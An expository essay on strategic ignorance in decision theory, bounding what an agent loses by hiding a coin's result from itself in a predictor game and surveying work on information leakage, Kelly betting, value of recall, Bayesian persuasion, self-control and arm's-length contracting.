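The loss from blinding grows in proportion to the number of bets if they are all on the same coin. Decisions that an agent doesn't foresee may instead depend on many different facts, each only slightly related to o. *Private Private Information* (2021) proves a limit that applies to this case. If several signals are independent of one another, the amounts of information they carry about some unknown can't add up to more than its entropy. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the limit also holds with o as the unknown and the facts behind the side decisions as the signals:

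Σ over i of I(Zᵢ; o) ≤ H(o).

The more of these facts o bears on, the less it can reveal about each. The combined ceiling is highest when all the decisions get equal shares of the information. For n decisions with the same range R, this gives

total loss in the side decisions ≤ R × √(n × H(o) / 2).

This bound grows with the square root of n. If o has two equally likely values and R is $4, blinding costs at most $23.55 across 100 such decisions, whereas it would cost $200 across 100 bets on a single coin.

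For example, suppose someone tosses 101 fair coins, and the agent can observe which side came up more often and place a $4 bet on each toss. Knowing the majority raises the chance of calling any one toss correctly from 50% to about 54%. This is worth 16 cents per bet, or about $16 in all, against a limit of $23.67. The limit doesn't hold if the facts are related, since every bet could then depend on the same toss.

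### A ceiling based on what the agent earns blind

Computer security researchers want to limit what an eavesdropper could gain from a leak without knowing what the eavesdropper wants. An agent that hides an observation from itself loses what an eavesdropper would gain from it, so the researchers' results apply here.

*Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) shows how easily one can overlook a use for information. A user's password is A, B or C, and the user must change it to a different letter. An onlooker then learns one letter that is not the new password. That letter has a 50% chance of being the old password, up from a third. If the user still uses the old password on Twitter, the onlooker has learned something about an account that the user didn't touch. An agent that listed only the decisions directly about the new password would miss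 this use.

Bordenabe and colleagues prove that one can bound such leaks without knowing which other facts they concern. In the simplest case, let x be the fact that o reports on. If no payoff is negative, then

payoff with o ≤ F × payoff without o,

where F = Σ over o of [ max over x of P(o | x) ].

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) contains a short proof for one family of payoffs, and the same steps work more widely. The first step is to write out the informed agent's payoff, and the second is to replace P(o | x), for each o, with its largest value over x. This replacement can't lower the payoff, and the result is F times the blind agent's payoff. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls the general result the "miracle" theorem, since one number covers every payoff function. In *An Operational Approach to Information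 Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) reach a measure of this kind by asking how much an observation could multiply the chance of guessing any function of x, even a randomized one.

Seeing the coin has an F of 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that sees it can earn at most double what a blind agent earns, the same limit found earlier for bets on the coin. A report that is right 90% of the time has an F of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A blind agent earns $2 on a $4 bet, so an agent with the report can earn at most 1.8 × $2 = $3.60, which is what it does earn.

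To use this ceiling, the agent only needs to estimate what it will earn from its side decisions without seeing the coin. If it expects $8, seeing the coin could at most double that, so blinding itself costs at most $8 there, less than the $10 it gains in the predicted decision. The ceiling also holds when the side decisions affect one another, because the agent can treat them all as one large decision. The slip of ten questions about the same coin reaches the ceiling, since seeing the coin exactly doubles what the agent earns from the questions.

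The drawback is that F does not depend on how likely each observation is. F is 2 even for the box that is 99% full, because a bookmaker could offer $1 for correctly saying "full" and $99 for correctly saying "empty". Seeing inside would then double the agent's expected earnings. On the ordinary $4 bet, the ceiling on the loss is $3.96, although the true loss is four cents. An agent that could lose money also has to add a constant to its payoffs to make them all nonnegative, which raises the ceiling further.

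### Bettors who reinvest

An agent that stakes its winnings on later bets can lose more by hiding information from itself, because the loss compounds. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler who hears the results of baseball games between equally matched teams over a private wire and can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler stakes everything on each game and doubles the money every time.

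If the wire is right with probability q, less than 1, staking everything still gives the highest expected capital, but the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction f of the capital each time instead. In the long run, the capital grows per game at the rate

q × log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − f),

where a rate of 1 means doubling. The rate is highest when f = 2q − 1. With a wire that is right 90% of the time, the gambler should stake 80% of the capital, which then grows at a rate of 0.53, or about 44% per game. Over ten games, this typically multiplies it by about 40.

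The rate of 0.53 is also the mutual information, in bits, between the wire and the result. A gambler without the wire can't grow the capital at all at these odds, so hiding the tips lowers the growth rate per round by exactly the mutual information. Kelly shows that the loss is the same when the odds aren't fair, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. Each game comes with its own tip, so this gambler would be hiding a series of observations instead of one.

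Barron and Cover extend this to investing in any market. An observation raises the growth rate by at most the mutual information, so each bit at most doubles the investor's wealth per period. A bit can also be worthless. In their example, one stock always returns the stake, while the other cuts it to either a half or three quarters. Learning which cut will happen provides one bit, but the investor should hold the first stock regardless. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) covers tips that arrive over time and may be related to earlier races. The gain in growth is then the *directed information*, which counts only what the tips received so far reveal about the next race.

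Kelly also describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximize his expected winnings on each bet. The agent in the coin case can't reinvest its winnings either, because it places all its side bets before it collects any money, so the ceilings in dollars are the right ones for it.

### The value of recall

Some agents hide information from themselves by erasing a fact they have already seen. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker et al.) defines the *value of recall* as what a player earns when it remembers everything it once knew, divided by what it earns with its actual memory. In one of the paper's games, a forgetful player earns 2/3 on average. With perfect recall, it earns 3/2, so the value of recall is 3/2 ÷ 2/3 = 2.25. If it could also see the outcome of a chance event, it would earn 2, but the value of recall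 excludes this further gain because the player never knew that outcome.

The ratio has no upper limit. Berker and colleagues describe a player, Lenny, who must choose left in the first half of a series of rounds and right in the second half, but whose memory is wiped before each round. He can do no better than choose at random. Over ten rounds he succeeds, on average, once in 1,024 tries, whereas with a working memory he would always succeed.

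For a single player who follows the best available strategy, forgetting matters only if the game has chance events or if the player, like Lenny, can face the same situation repeatedly without knowing it. Berker and colleagues bound the value of recall by β/α, where β depends on how the chance events branch and α depends on how likely the player is to reach an outcome by randomizing in the situations it can't tell apart. β is 1 when there are no chance events. Lenny's α is 1/1,024, so the bound is exact for him.

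Another player in the paper, Dory, sees which of n equally likely outcomes has occurred. To win, she has to copy it twice, but she forgets it after the first copy. She therefore wins with probability 1/n instead of 1, which again matches the bound, since β is n and α is 1. For an agent that sees a fair coin, erases the result and faces no repeated situations, β is 2. Forgetting therefore at most halves its earnings in the side decisions, which is the same limit F gives. These bounds assume that no payoff is negative and that nobody else responds to the player. They don't cover the predicted decision, where remembering can lower the player's earnings.

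Calculating the ratio exactly is NP-hard, even for a single player. Choosing which memories to restore when the player can get back only a limited number is also NP-hard, and would remain so even if we could instantly find the best payoff in any single-player game.

The value of recall doesn't measure what an agent loses by never looking. Suppose one agent guesses how a coin landed without seeing it, while another sees the coin, erases the result and then guesses. Both are right half the time, and both would always be right if they knew the result. But the value of recall is 2 for the agent that forgot and 1 for the agent that never looked, because the second agent has nothing to remember.

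Berker and colleagues point out that this difference depends on how one describes the game. Suppose we add a moment before each decision when the player sees where it is in the game, has only one possible move, and then forgets what it saw. This doesn't change how the game is played, but everything the player never knew now counts as something it forgot. The ratio then reflects every fact the player lacked, so it may greatly overstate the loss from hiding o. To measure that loss for an agent that never looks at o and otherwise forgets nothing, one should add only one glimpse of o.

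## Reduce the loss by hiding less

Blinding hides the coin's result from every decision, although only the choice whether to share after tails needs this protection. An agent that can't commit to a policy may still be able to hide less by looking later, hiding only part of the information, letting someone else use it, or letting itself see some of it at random.

### Look once the predicted decision is over

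Suppose the agent must decide by noon whether to share, but the bookmaker takes bets until the evening. The agent can share blind, look at the coin after noon and then win every bet. It earns

10 + 4n,

so it loses only the direct $20 compared with the best commitment, however many bets there are. It also does better than an agent that looks unbound, which earns 4n.

Each bet that closes before noon still costs the agent $2, so waiting is better than looking immediately only if fewer than five bets close early. If the bookmaker withdraws a bet before the evening with probability w, the agent earns $4(1 − w) on average by waiting and $2 by guessing now, so it should wait unless withdrawal is more likely than not.

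The predicted decision has to be final. If the agent could cancel its $40 payment in the afternoon, it would look at the coin, see tails and cancel. The predictor would foresee this and pay nothing on heads.

Waiting works less well if the predictor will come back to the same coin. Suppose it makes the same offer about one toss every day for five days and settles up at the end. An agent that looks after the first day earns $10 from the predictor, while one that stays blind all week earns $50. The agent then has to guess in every bet that closes during the week. (If the predictor tosses a new coin each day, the agent can safely look at the old ones.)

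When the agent doesn't know whether another offer is coming, looking is never entirely safe. If the chance of one more offer is p, staying blind is worth 10p dollars, and looking is worth $2 for each bet about to close. With one such bet, the agent should look if p is below 20%. With five, looking is worth $10, so the agent has no reason to wait even if another offer is certain.

### Hide only the part that does harm

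Many observations have several parts, and the trouble may come from only one of them. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, describe a voter who wants to judge a candidate on policy but expects to be swayed by scandals on election day. The voter can mute news about scandals and keep reading about policy.

The agent in the coin case could do something similar if its side bets were about whether the coin stopped to the left or right of a line on the table. Someone could tell the agent where the coin stopped without telling it which side was up. If the two facts are unrelated, the agent wins every bet and still shares, so it again gets 10 + 4n dollars.

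This fails if the coin's location is evidence of how it landed. Suppose a coin that lands heads comes to rest on the left 75% of the time, and a coin that lands tails comes to rest on the right 75% of the time. Hearing "right" is then as bad as hearing "tails" from a friend who is correct 75% of the time. The agent refuses to share, the predictor usually foresees this, and the agent loses most of the protection.

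An assistant who knows both facts can sometimes tell the agent the place without revealing which side came up. She always names the place in the less common cases, which are heads on the right and tails on the left. In the common cases, she names it a third of the time and otherwise says nothing. Heads is then 50% likely after "left", after "right" and after silence, so the agent has the same reason to share as before. It learns the place half the time and guesses otherwise, which earns it $3 per bet. It would earn $2 knowing neither fact and $4 always knowing the place, so keeping the side secret loses $1 of the $2 that knowing the place would add.

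*Private Private Information* gives a general procedure for making such messages as informative as possible when the fact of interest has two values. The place and the side that came up share only about 0.19 bits of information. Removing just those would leave about 0.81 bits, but the assistant's message provides only half a bit. The paper proves that there is always such a shortfall when the secret reveals something about the fact but doesn't settle it.

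The agent may not need complete secrecy. Sharing costs $40 and can bring in $100 on heads, so it can be worthwhile when heads is somewhat less than 50% likely, but not when it is less than 40% likely. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) studies messages that may reveal a limited amount about a secret. One can build such a message by first revealing as much about the secret as the limit allows, then adding whatever else can be said without revealing more about it.

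### Let another part see and act

The agent can also stay blind while something else uses the information. Ahmed and Salow describe a computer that can bet according to the metal in a coin without telling its owner what the metal is. In the coin case, the agent could have such a computer bet on whichever side came up, and could then decide about sharing without knowing the result. This again earns 10 + 4n. A politician's blind trust works in much the same way, since the trustee trades without telling the politician which shares the trust holds.

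If the computer can also make the $40 payment, the agent can do better by programming it to share only on tails. An evidential agent that hasn't seen the coin will choose this program even after the predictor has made its forecast, because choosing it is evidence that the predictor expected sharing on tails. The program is worth $30, as much as the best commitment, provided the predictor counts what the computer does as the agent's own action. A causal agent would program the computer to refuse, for the same reason it refuses when blind.

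An agent that keeps the sharing decision for itself must make sure it receives nothing from the computer. The computer's winnings would reveal the coin's result, and so would a request for more money after a loss. Even the time taken to place a bet could reveal it, if bets on heads and tails take different amounts of time.

Some messages, however, are safe to leave in the open. *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild* (Cavounidis, Furlan and Georgiadis-Harris, 2025) studies messages that reveal a fact to anyone who holds a particular piece of private information and reveal nothing to anyone else. Suppose a friend tells the betting part of the agent how a coin landed, and the friend is right 75% of the time whether it landed heads or tails. A note saying "your friend was right" or "your friend was wrong" then gives the betting part the answer. The part that decides about sharing didn't hear the friend,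 and the friend is equally likely to be right on heads and on tails, so that part learns nothing about the coin from the note.

Not every private signal can act as a key in this way. The earlier witness always says "heads" when the coin lands heads, but also says "heads" on half of the tails. To reveal nothing by itself, a note must be as likely on tails as on heads. But for the note and the witness's statement to reveal the coin together, any note that can appear on heads must mean "heads" to someone who heard the witness say "heads". This leaves no note to use when the coin landed tails and the witness said "heads".

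*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) suggests that language models are well suited to this kind of division. Separate instances of a model can each hold private information, check one another's reasoning for leaks and commit to forgetting the exchange, with special hardware to make the forgetting verifiable. People find it harder to hide information from themselves and usually need a second person's help.

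### Let some of the information through at random

Delay and division don't help if the agent has to make all its decisions itself before noon, but it can still use a noisy filter. Suppose an assistant looks at the coin and says "heads" with probability x if it landed heads, and always keeps quiet if it landed tails.

An agent that hears "heads" refuses to share. This doesn't affect the payment, because the predictor looks only at what the agent would do on tails, when it would hear nothing. If the agent hears nothing and shares, it shows that it would have shared on tails, so it will get the $100 if the coin landed heads. The chance of heads after silence is

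(1 − x) / (2 − x),

and sharing is worthwhile if this is at least 40%, which means that x can be at most 1/3.

The limit is easy to check with a die. On heads, the assistant rolls it and speaks only if it shows a 1 or a 2. Out of six typical tosses, three land tails and three land heads, and she announces one of the heads. Two of the five silent tosses are therefore heads. Sharing after silence brings in 40% of $100 and costs $40, so the agent is exactly indifferent. (The calculations below assume that it then shares.)

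The filter improves both kinds of decision. In the predicted decision, the agent saves $40 whenever it hears "heads", which happens with probability x/2, so that decision is worth 10 + 20x. In the side bets, the agent bets on heads if it hears "heads" and on tails otherwise. It is right on every tails and on a share x of the heads, and earns 2 + 2x per bet. In total, it earns

(10 + 20x) + n(2 + 2x).

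With n side bets, full blinding earns 20 + 2n dollars less than the best commitment, and the filter recovers a fraction x of that loss, however many side bets there are. At x = 1/3 and with ten bets, the agent earns about $43.30 with the filter, compared with $30 for full blinding and $40 for looking unbound. At that x, filtering beats looking unbound for up to 12 bets, while full blinding does so only for up to four.

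| Method, with ten side bets | Predicted decision | Side bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blinding | $10.00 | $20.00 | $30.00 |
| Looking unbound | $0.00 | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Best filter | $16.67 | $26.67 | $43.33 |
| Staying blind until noon, or letting a computer bet | $10.00 | $40.00 | $50.00 |
| The same, with the best filter before noon | $16.67 | $40.00 | $56.67 |
| Best commitment | $30.00 | $40.00 | $70.00 |

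Setting x = 1 in the formula gives 30 + 4n, the value of the best commitment. The filter can't reach this value because, without noise, silence would mean tails for certain and the agent would refuse.

If x goes even slightly above 1/3, the agent stops sharing and the predictor stops paying. The total for ten bets then drops from $43.33 to about $26.67, which is less than the total under full blinding. An agent that isn't sure of the exact stakes should therefore leave a margin. At x = 0.3, it gives up only $1.33.

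The filter must also reveal heads rather than tails. Announcing heads is safe because the agent's action on heads passes the test for harmless conditioning. If the assistant instead announced a third of the tails and none of the heads, the agent would refuse whenever she spoke. A predictor that foresaw when she would speak would then withhold a third of its payments, and the predicted decision would be worth nothing.

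The stronger the agent's reason to share, the more the filter can reveal. If sharing cost $20 instead of $40, the agent would still share when heads was 20% likely, so the assistant could announce three quarters of the heads and recover three quarters of the loss. If sharing costs $40 but the predictor is only 95% accurate, the assistant can announce only one in five heads. At 90% accuracy, a blind agent is indifferent to sharing, so the filter can't reveal anything. A filter doesn't help a causal agent, which refuses to share after silence whatever x is.

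### Designing what a later self will see

Economists call this kind of problem *Bayesian persuasion*. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses what a receiver will learn. The receiver knows how the sender chose and then does whatever seems best. For an agent with a filter, the sender is the present self and the receiver is the self that decides whether to share.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions from a judge who wants to be right. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and after a complete one she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge thinks an implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, even though she knows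 how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The filter at x = 1/3 likewise groups only as many heads with the tails as it takes to keep the agent willing to share. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, an optimal design leaves the receiver effectively indifferent between two actions whenever the receiver remains uncertain.

The sender can't move the receiver's beliefs in only one direction, because their average has to equal the receiver's starting belief. The agent hears "heads" a sixth of the time and is then certain of heads. The rest of the time it hears nothing and gives heads a 40% chance, so its average belief is still 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so a sender can produce any distribution of beliefs with the right average.

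They also show that full disclosure is best if the sender's payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, meaning that the sender earns more on average from a spread of beliefs than from the average belief. If the function is concave, silence is best. In a side bet on the coin, the payoff is convex, since the agent earns $4 when it is certain either way and $2 at 50%. Full disclosure is therefore best, which agrees with Good's theorem.

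In the predicted decision, the agent's payoff after hearing "heads" is $100 if it would share after silence and nothing if it wouldn't. So the present self can't value each belief separately and then take an average, as Kamenica and Gentzkow do. It has to work out the later self's whole plan first.

A filter is still a limited commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal or distort the result once it is known. Similarly, if the assistant stays silent, the agent must be unable to ask it what the result was.

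### Warnings for people with weak self-control

*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer et al., 2022) applies the same approach to people who give too much weight to the present. In its model, a person can consume something on each of two occasions. Each time brings one unit of pleasure at once and may bring a larger harm later. The person doesn't know the risk, and someone who does decides what to reveal. The conflict is only between what the person wants now and what they will want on the second occasion, so no predictor is involved.

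In one of the paper's examples, the later harm amounts to three units and the person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Judged from the first occasion, consuming both times is better than abstaining both times if the risk of harm is below 50%, and worse if it is above. But the person will abstain only if they believe the risk is above two thirds. If they believe it is between 50% and two thirds, they consume even though they would prefer to abstain both times.

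Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Then the person's expected payoff, judged from the first occasion, is as follows.

| What the person learns | What the person does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always consumes | 0 |
| The exact risk | Consumes if it is below two thirds | 0.333 |
| Only whether it is above 50% | Consumes if it is below 50% | 0.375 |
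| The exact risk, after committing to a rule | Follows the rule | 0.417 |

The coarse warning works because the average risk among people who receive it is 75%, which is high enough to make them all abstain. Someone whose own risk is 55% would not abstain if told the exact figure, but does after receiving the warning. Mariotti and colleagues prove that some warning of this type, with a single cutoff, always achieves the best result possible with information alone.

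A stronger bias toward the present makes the warning less effective. If the person gives the future only 40% of the weight of the present, they abstain only if they think the risk is at least 83%. Everyone with a risk above 58% would now do better to abstain, but if the warning went to all of them, their average risk would be just 79%, and nobody would listen. The best warning therefore goes only to people with a risk above 67%. Those with a risk between 58% and 67% get no warning and consume to their own harm, because including them would make the warning too weak to persuade anyone.

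A person who could commit to a rule would want to know the exact risk. For risks between one third and two thirds, the best rule in the example is to consume once and then stop, but nobody in the model does this without a commitment. So a well-chosen warning can be better than both ignorance and full information but still worse than a commitment, like the filter in the coin case.

### When the later self may learn more elsewhere

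The calculations so far assume that the later self sees only what the earlier self arranged for it to see. Kitano and Yanagita find that without this assumption, hiding the tempting part of an observation can backfire.

Suppose electing a candidate with good policies is worth 1 to a voter and electing one with bad policies is worth −1. But on election day, the voter will also add 2 for a clean record and subtract 2 for a scandal. Half of the candidates have good policies and, independently, half have a clean record. If the voter learns only about policy, they approve the candidates with good policies and reject the others, which is worth 0.5 on average.

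Now suppose that a news feed adds slanted reports. Among candidates with good policies, it spreads rumors about everyone with a scandal and a third of those with a clean record. A candidate who is the subject of a rumor then has a 75% chance of having a scandal, which is just high enough that the voter may reject them. The voter may therefore reject two thirds of the candidates with good policies. If the feed praises candidates with bad policies in the same way, the voter may approve two thirds of them. The average payoff then falls to about −0.17.

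A voter who fears this can do better by learning in advance which candidates have scandals and nothing about their policies. They will then approve every clean candidate and reject the others, whatever they later learn about policy. This is worth nothing on average, but later reports can't make it worse. Kitano and Yanagita prove that in such cases learning about the scandals is the best protection against the worst possible feed.

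This standard is very cautious. With these numbers, muting the scandals is still better unless the chance of the worst feed is above 75%. If the voter learned everything in the end, muting would be worth nothing, the same as reading about the scandals first. The harm comes from partial and slanted reports. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) covers less extreme beliefs, such as a present self that assigns some probability to its later self learning everything.

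Some evidence suggests that partial leaks matter in practice. *Information and Temptation* (2023) reports an experiment in which almost half of the participants showed signs of being tempted by information they didn't want. These participants placed less value on committing to avoid the information when they would get part of it anyway.

If leaks are possible, the agent in the coin case should use a smaller x for its filter than the calculation recommends, or none at all. With x = 1/3, silence leaves the agent on the verge of refusing, so even the faintest further hint of tails will make it refuse. A fully blind agent starts from 50% and can hear a weak hint without changing its mind.

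### Committing to what one learns or to what one does

An agent can influence its later self by restricting what it will know or what it will be able to do. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) proves that, under fairly general conditions, any problem of one kind has the same structure as some problem of the other kind, but with different payoffs. With the same payoffs, the two restrictions lead to different behavior.

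In their example, a number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and a person wants to choose an action as close to it as possible. If they learn only whether the number is above 1/3, they choose 1/6 or 2/3, the midpoints of the two ranges. If they learn the exact number but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, they switch from the first to the second at 5/12, the halfway point. Neither restriction can reproduce the other's result, so an agent that can use only one may miss an outcome the other would have produced.

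In the coin case, restricting actions earns more than the best filter if there are more than five side bets, and less if there are fewer than five. An agent that gives up the option to refuse can look at the coin at once, share whatever it sees and win every bet. With n side bets, it earns 10 + 4n, compared with about 16.67 + 2.67n from the best filter. Committing to a complete policy is better than either, because it can require different actions on heads and tails.

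*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) measures how much a commitment to actions can add. In the paper's model, a firm must decide how much capacity to build. Headquarters can commission a study of future demand, which a regional manager will also see, and then asks the manager about local conditions that only she knows. She wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong, so good news about demand makes her advice less credible.

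If headquarters commits only to the study, it does best to blur the results. In the main example, a study that revealed demand exactly would let the manager credibly distinguish five levels of local conditions when demand is weak and none when it is strong. The best study lets her distinguish four levels after one report and two after the other. Headquarters' expected loss is about 0.0243 with the best study, 0.0259 with the exact study and 0.0273 with no study.

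If headquarters can also commit to how it will act on the manager's advice, the loss falls to about 0.0067, 72% less than with the best study alone. It then lets the manager choose any capacity up to a ceiling and doesn't run a study. The ceiling controls her bias directly. A study would make the conflict smaller in some cases and larger in others, and under a ceiling the larger conflicts would add more to the loss than the smaller ones would remove.

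An agent that commits in the coin case wants to see the coin, but headquarters prefers not to know about demand because the manager sees the study too. Jain and Roy also consider a firm that keeps the raw data to itself and publishes only a coarse report. The firm loses no precision in its own forecast, because the manager's advice depends only on what the firm publishes. Keeping the result private wouldn't protect the agent in the coin case in the same way, since the predictor responds to what the agent would do with the knowledge.

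Even when it commits to actions, headquarters sometimes wants a study. If strong demand would create a serious enough conflict, the best study may confirm strong demand in some of the cases where it occurs. Headquarters then knows to leave the manager little or no discretion.

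## Check whether a commitment is possible and believed

In the coin case, the best commitment earns more than any method of hiding the coin. This assumes that the agent can bind itself, that others treat a bound agent no worse than a blind one, and that fixing a policy doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff. If one of these assumptions fails, blinding may be the right choice despite what the agent loses by it.

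### When the agent cannot bind its later self

The argument that a committed agent can copy any blind one works only if the agent can adopt any policy it likes. An agent that can't bind its later self can only stay blind, or look and then do whatever seems best. In the coin case, such an agent should stay blind if there are fewer than five side bets.

A deposit would make the missing policies available again. The agent could leave $50 with a friend, who returns it unless the coin lands tails and the agent refuses to share. Refusing on tails would then save $40 but forfeit $50, so the agent shares, never loses the deposit, and earns the full 30 + 4n. The friend has to see both the coin and what the agent does. If she sees only whether the agent shares, she can keep the deposit whenever it refuses, and the agent will share however the coin lands. It then earns 10 + 4n, which is better than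 blinding if there are any side bets. If she can't see what the agent does, no deposit will work.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study an agent that can't commit to what it will consume or how much it will learn. Consuming may harm it later, and its earlier and later selves disagree about how much to consume. It doesn't know how large the harm is, but it can find out gradually and for free. Carrillo and Mariotti show that the agent may stop learning before it finds out. Every equilibrium in which it stops early leaves some of its successive selves better off than the equilibrium in which it learns everything, and none worse off.

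Suppose the person with weak self-control from the earlier example decides today which tests to take and tomorrow whether to consume. Consuming brings one unit of pleasure and may cause three units of harm. Tomorrow, as before, they will consume if they think the risk of harm is below two thirds. Today, they give the pleasure and the harm equal weight because both are in the future, so they consider consuming worthwhile only if the risk is below one third. The risk is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. One test shows whether it is 10%, and a further test would tell 50% from 90%.

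Without any test, the person puts the risk at 50% and consumes, for an expected payoff of −0.5. After one test, they consume if the risk is 10%; otherwise they put it at 70% and abstain. This raises the expected payoff to 0.23. If they take the further test, they will also consume when the risk is 50%, and the expected payoff falls to 0.07, so they should stop after one test. A person who could commit to abstaining unless the risk is 10% would also get 0.23, and could then safely take the further test. Committing would be better than stopping after one test if the exact risk were useful for something else, such as choosing insurance.

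The person in this example will want the further test tomorrow, just before deciding, so stopping today helps only if it will be too late to test by then. Blinding can therefore require its own commitment not to look later. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, nothing enforces this. Each later self could keep learning but chooses not to, because the selves after it would also know whatever it learned.

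People who judge others have a similar problem if they can't stop a fact from influencing them. *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance* (Fath, Zhang and Larrick, 2025) reviews research on evaluators who choose not to learn irrelevant or potentially biasing facts. An evaluator could learn such a fact and resolve to ignore it, but might not succeed. Blinding is also difficult because, according to the review, curiosity and mistaken beliefs about how useful the biasing fact would be affect whether people want to blind themselves.

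Forgetting sometimes does exactly as well as commitment. Schlegel and Sun give an example they credit to Wei Dai, in which a pharmacist sells a pill to the same customer on two days. The pill is worth the same to the customer each day, and the pharmacist thinks any value from $0 to $1 is equally likely. A pharmacist who remembers the first day charges 30 cents then. On the second day, he charges 60 cents if the customer bought on the first day and 30 cents if not. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if the pill is worth at least 60 cents. The pharmacist therefore has a 40% chance of earning 90 cents over the two days and a 30% chance of earning 30 cents, so he earns 45 cents on average.

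A pharmacist who forgets the customer charges 50 cents each day. Half the time the customer buys on both days, so the pharmacist earns 50 cents on average. He would earn the same by committing to charge 50 cents on both days, and he could still remember which other medicines the customer takes.

### Keeping workers at arm's length

An employer may prefer to stay uninformed so that a worker's excuses can't sway her. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that the worker's incentives may weaken if the employer can learn about performance more easily. A better-informed employer has more trouble committing to a threat, because her promise not to renegotiate is less credible.

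Suppose half of workers are skilled. An unskilled worker always fails at the job. A skilled one succeeds 90% of the time if he works hard and 40% if he doesn't. Hard work costs him $10, and keeping the job is worth $30 to him. Each success earns the employer $100. Next year, a skilled worker will be worth $40 more to the employer than a new hire, and an unskilled one $40 less.

If the employer sees only results, she dismisses anyone who fails, because only one in eleven of the workers who fail is skilled. A skilled worker can then expect $17 if he works hard and $12 if he doesn't, so he works hard. If she can see how skilled he is, she will keep him even after a failure, so he doesn't work hard and saves himself the $10. The chance of a success falls from 45% to 20%, which costs her $25.

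At arm's length, the employer can't pardon skilled workers who tried hard but were unlucky. There is a 5% chance that she will dismiss such a worker, which costs her $2 on average. She also lacks information she could have used for other decisions, such as whom to train or promote.

If she could commit, she would do slightly better by learning who is skilled and pardoning a third of their failures. A skilled worker would then expect $18 whether he worked hard or not, just enough to keep him working. She would save a third of the $2 and could use the information elsewhere. This requires a contract that neither side can reopen. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) make the same argument about contracts in general. Letting a contract depend on more facts can improve it, and can make it worse only if the parties can renegotiate.

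Better information can also make an employer too harsh. Zhu (2019) describes an employer who monitors a worker privately and then reports what she saw. Some kinds of extra information would let her extract a lot of effort, but very inefficiently. She would like to promise restraint, but nobody can verify her reports, so the promise isn't credible. The two sides therefore agree in advance on a contract that limits her power to punish. Effort falls, and she is worse off than with poorer monitoring.

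A firm can face this problem before it hires anyone. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance Is Bliss*, model a firm that hires a manager, gets a private signal of whether the project will succeed, and then decides whether to invest. The signal is too subjective to write into a contract, so the firm can't commit to ignoring it. Suppose the firm invests only if success is at least 60% likely, and managers earn nothing unless it invests. If the signal reveals nothing, only managers with at least a 60% chance of success will apply. If the signal is right 90% of the time, a favorable one raises a 14% chance of success to 60%, so managers with chances as low as 14% apply too. If managers' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average applicant's chance falls from 80% to 57%.

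Knowing more also helps the firm avoid bad investments. Feng and colleagues find that this benefit is larger for firms whose information is already good, while a small improvement can hurt a firm whose information is poor. If a court could verify the signal, the firm could commit to an investment policy based on it instead of relying on noise.

Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, compare the two remedies for someone who judges projects, such as a journal referee. The evaluator can't commit to a standard, but she can decide beforehand whether to learn each author's ability. If she learns it, she is too lenient with able authors, which weakens their incentive to do good work. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard and often gives better incentives, but it withholds information that would help her choose the best projects. Taylor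 and Yildirim show that she should prefer blind review if most authors are able, if acceptance is worth a lot to them, or if she can judge a project's quality precisely without knowing who wrote it.

### When ignorance is easier to prove than a promise

An agent may be able to commit to a policy but unable to convince others that it has. They will then treat it as if it had looked at the information without committing, which is worse than how they treat a blind agent. This breaks the assumption that a sighted agent committed to a constant policy is treated the same as a blind agent following that policy.

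Suppose the person who pays the $100 in the coin case isn't a perfect predictor and has to go by what the agent can show her. She can check that the agent hasn't seen the coin, and she knows that a blind agent will share. If the agent says it has bound itself to share only on tails, she believes it with probability b. Otherwise she assumes that it would refuse, and she doesn't pay. The commitment is then worth

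50b − 20 + 4n,

compared with 10 + 2n for blinding. With no side bets, commitment is better only if b is above 60%. With three side bets, b has to be above 48%. With five or more, blinding is never better than simply looking, so the agent should commit if b is above 40% and otherwise look unbound.

Berker and colleagues describe a game between an investment bot, Bobble, and its customer, Alice, that shows how much can depend on proof. If Alice starts with 10 cents, the game pays as follows.

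| What happens | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | $0 | $0.10 |
| Bobble cheats during the free trial | $0 | $0.20 |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then cheats | $3 | $0 |
| Bobble cooperates throughout | $2 | $1 |

If Alice trusts a forgetful Bobble that cooperates with probability p at each stage, Bobble's expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1, so Bobble always cooperates. Alice walks away from a Bobble with a perfect memory. Memory therefore lowers Bobble's payoff from $2 to nothing and Alice's from $1 to 10 cents.

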